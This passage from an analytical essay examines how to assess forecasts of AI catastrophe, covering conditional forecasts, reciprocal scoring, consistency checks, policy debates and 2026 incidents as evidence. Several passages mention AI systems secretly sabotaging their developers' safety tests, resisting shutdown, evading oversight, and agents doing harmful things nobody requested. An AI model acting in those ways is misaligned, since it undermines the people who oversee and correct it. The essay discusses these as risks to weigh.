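One way to judge forecasters sooner is to ask them about events that should come before a catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends using several such events at once. Each should be closely related to the long-run outcome but only loosely related to the others, so that it adds new information. Karger et al. admit that the questions easiest to settle are often the least relevant.

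An intermediate event can provide evidence for one camp over another only if they give it different probabilities. Tournament participants estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can) exists. Superforecasters said 1% and experts said 9%. If he does, the outcome will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1.

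The 2026 panel estimated the chance of a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and the median superforecaster 70%. These estimates are so close that the outcome will be of little use in judging which group is better. It will be somewhat more useful for judging the public, whose median was 35%.

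Forecasters thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and AI errors in critical infrastructure. An expert could expect both without believing that AI will ever try to take control from people, so 50 deaths from a power failure would be weak evidence for Hubinger's 10%.

Even a clear definition can exclude a closely related event. The median expert gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

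### Conditional forecasts

Forecasters can also estimate how likely a catastrophe would be if AI developed in a particular way. The 2026 panel considered one world where AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and another where it matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical work.

| AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
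| Median expert, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An expert might estimate a 2% chance of catastrophe from AI by 2050, but a 5% chance if AI progress is rapid. If progress does turn out to be rapid, she should raise her overall estimate to about 5%, unless she has also learned something reassuring. Researchers can check whether she does this without waiting for a catastrophe.

Forecasts by the institute's AI models allow a similar check within months. Each model forecast the best score on an index of AI capabilities for March 2027, then estimated the risk of catastrophe by 2030 if the score reached the high end of that forecast. This estimate was about 1.4 times the one it gave without that condition. If the score is that high in March and the models' forecasts of catastrophe have fallen without a good reason, either the new forecasts or the old ones are flawed.

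A forecaster can pass this test and still be wrong about the risk, since she may update consistently from a bad starting point. The conditional forecast is also hard to score. If progress is slow, nobody will learn whether 5% was right for rapid progress, and if it is rapid, there will be only one outcome to judge it by. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) points out that AI forecasters now match the best humans on ordinary questions, but that researchers don't yet know how well this skill carries over to conditional ones.

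### Forecasting other forecasters

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions that won't have an answer for decades. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what other superforecasters and experts would say. The institute could check those predictions immediately and reward the most accurate participants. In theory, when everyone is trying to predict a group of careful forecasters, the best strategy is to work out what a careful person would conclude from the evidence. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock note that this works only if the rules prevent participants from colluding or settling on a lazy guess.

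People who were better at predicting their colleagues' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% among all AI experts. It was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. The lower estimates would deserve more weight if skill at predicting colleagues carried over to predicting AI, and Hadshar reports some evidence that it does over short periods.

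There is good reason to give this result little weight. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom know one another and often discuss forecasting. Predicting a group well also doesn't help if the group is wrong. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which it later did, and a participant who predicted that figure exactly would have got an excellent reciprocal score.

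Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried the other participants were. This error is a mild reason to doubt the worried group's judgment, but it is not direct evidence about AI.

### Checks for consistency

Researchers can also test whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent with each other. The 2026 experts do reasonably well on one such test. If slow and rapid progress are the only two possibilities, their overall forecasts should be an average of their forecasts for each, weighted by how likely they think each is. Their figures for 2030, 2050 and 2100 imply that they gave rapid progress a 24%, 25% and 38% chance, respectively. These chances should be equal, since all three describe AI progress by 2030, and they are fairly close given how rounded the forecasts are.

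The superforecasters' 2022 estimates fit together less well. Their median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1%, but their medians for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%. They may have thought unnamed causes were about as dangerous as all the named ones together, or they may have been careless with such small numbers. The gap is a warning sign rather than proof of an error, because medians from a group need not add up exactly as one person's probabilities should.

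The forecasters who answered a follow-up survey gave a median probability of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, but 1% if AGI arrived by 2070. Anyone who held both estimates could give AGI at most a 22.5% chance of arriving by 2070. In 2026 the panel's median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and an even chance of this happening by 2047 if it happens at all, which amounts to about 40% by 2047. The definitions and the people differ between the two sets of forecasts, but anyone who kept the 1% estimate and adopted the newer timeline should put the risk of extinction at 0.4% or more.

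The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. When the institute asked members of the public to give the chance of extinction as odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of as a percentage, their estimates were about a million times lower. Wording probably sways experts and superforecasters less, but nobody seems to have tested them in the same way. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. A difference between 0.1% and 0.4% may therefore mean very little, though a difference between 0.1% and 10% is harder to dismiss.

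### Agreed likelihood ratios and structured debate

Opponents could also agree in advance on what an observation would mean. Suppose two people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and 1%. They agree that the chance of an AI system secretly sabotaging its developers' safety tests by 2030 is 50% if AI is heading for catastrophe and 10% if it is not.

| | Before | If the failure occurs | If it does not |
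|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 10% | 36% | 5.8% |
| Sceptic | 1% | 4.8% | 0.56% |

This arrangement makes it harder for either forecaster to explain away bad news, but it can't show which of them started from the better estimate. Both multiply their odds by the same number, so the worried forecaster's odds are 11 times the sceptic's both before and after 2030. To learn which was the better forecaster, they need an event on which their predictions differ.

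For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most.

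Participants expected the answer to even one of the best questions to close the gap between the sceptics and the worried group by only about one percentage point out of 20. The debate did not bring the groups much closer either. They agreed more about the very long run. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity within a thousand years. Much of the dispute therefore seems to be about how soon AI could do such damage, and whether people would have time to respond.

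This is discouraging for anyone who hopes the next few years will settle the matter, but it may be too pessimistic. People are poor at predicting what would change their minds, and some of the sceptics might react more strongly to a real event than to a description of it.

### Whether policymakers should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. People usually justify a probability in one of three ways. An insurer can count similar past events, an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from a well-tested theory, and a forecaster can rely on judgment that has proved accurate before. Narayanan and Kapoor think all three fail here, because AI has never caused an extinction, no accepted theory predicts one, and a good record on elections or benchmarks doesn't show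 skill at judging rare and unprecedented disasters. They worry that a precise number makes a guess look like knowledge, and that governments might use it to justify drastic restrictions.

The evidence from the tournament mostly supports those who doubt that such estimates are reliable. The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differed by a factor of eight, neither group was more accurate on other questions, and the public's answers changed a millionfold with the wording of the question.

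Governments have to act on some view of the risk, even if nobody puts a number on it. The officials who wrote "serious possibility" in 1951 also had odds in mind, but their readers could not tell what those odds were. Giving a number with a wide range is more honest than using a vague phrase, provided that people report the range.

Some decisions don't need a precise number. In the tournament, participants said how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share, although they disagreed widely about how dangerous it is. Testing AI systems and preparing for accidents could be worthwhile whether the risk is 0.4% or 3%. Banning advanced AI would mean giving up a great deal, so the case for it depends much more on which figure is right. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing for measures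 like a ban.

Harford also objects that even an accurate number might not be useful. He describes a computer manufacturer that carefully forecast total demand for computing power but failed to ask whether customers would still want its large mainframes. Similarly, a government can't tell from "10%" whether to worry about engineered viruses, cyberattacks or systems that resist shutdown. This is a good reason to ask for more than a number, which the better forecasters already provide, but a weaker reason to do without one.

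### Incidents as evidence

Nuclear weapons have been capable of killing millions for most of the past eighty years, but AI has no comparable record. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). If so, both Hubinger and his critics would have expected the years so far to pass safely, and the absence of a catastrophe hardly favours either. Calculations like the rule of three do not apply here, because AI in 2026 is so different from AI in 2022.

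More public information exists about AI's smaller failures, though. Soviet officers hid the B-59 incident for almost forty years, while AI developers disclosed several incidents in 2026 within months. In these cases, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, did harmful things nobody had asked for. Axios says they resemble the rogue AI some people fear.

Most of these incidents did not come close to wiping out humanity. Axios lists what AI would have to do much better before it could do that, including long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. The incidents are more like the tyre bursts Concorde had before its crash than the crash itself. They show that some parts of a possible disaster do occur, but not how often those parts would occur together.

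The tournament's record of what each side expected in 2022 helps in judging what the incidents mean. Worried participants argued that AI systems might have an incentive to prevent people from shutting them down. Some sceptics replied that AI would have no ill intent, others that people would not give it control of critical systems, and others that people would defend themselves. In 2026, some panelists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

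The incidents count against only some of these sceptics. Suppose a worried forecaster had put the chance of harmful behaviour of this kind by 2026 at 90%. A sceptic who thought AI would do as it was told might have said 20%. Another, who expected early failures followed by better protection, might have said 80%. The incidents would favour the worried forecaster over the first sceptic by 4.5 to 1, but over the second by only 1.1 to 1. What governments and companies do next is a better test of the second sceptic's view.

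As with false alarms in the Cold War, people can see the same incident as a lucky escape or as a safeguard that worked. Counting incidents doesn't settle which it was, because the count depends on how many agents are in use and how much their developers disclose. If incidents double while agents do ten times as much work, the rate per task falls by 80%. Sceptics would see this as a sign that developers are learning to control AI. A worried forecaster might answer that more capable systems are better at hiding what they do. That is possible, but she should say so before the figures come out and explain what independent auditors would find if she is right.
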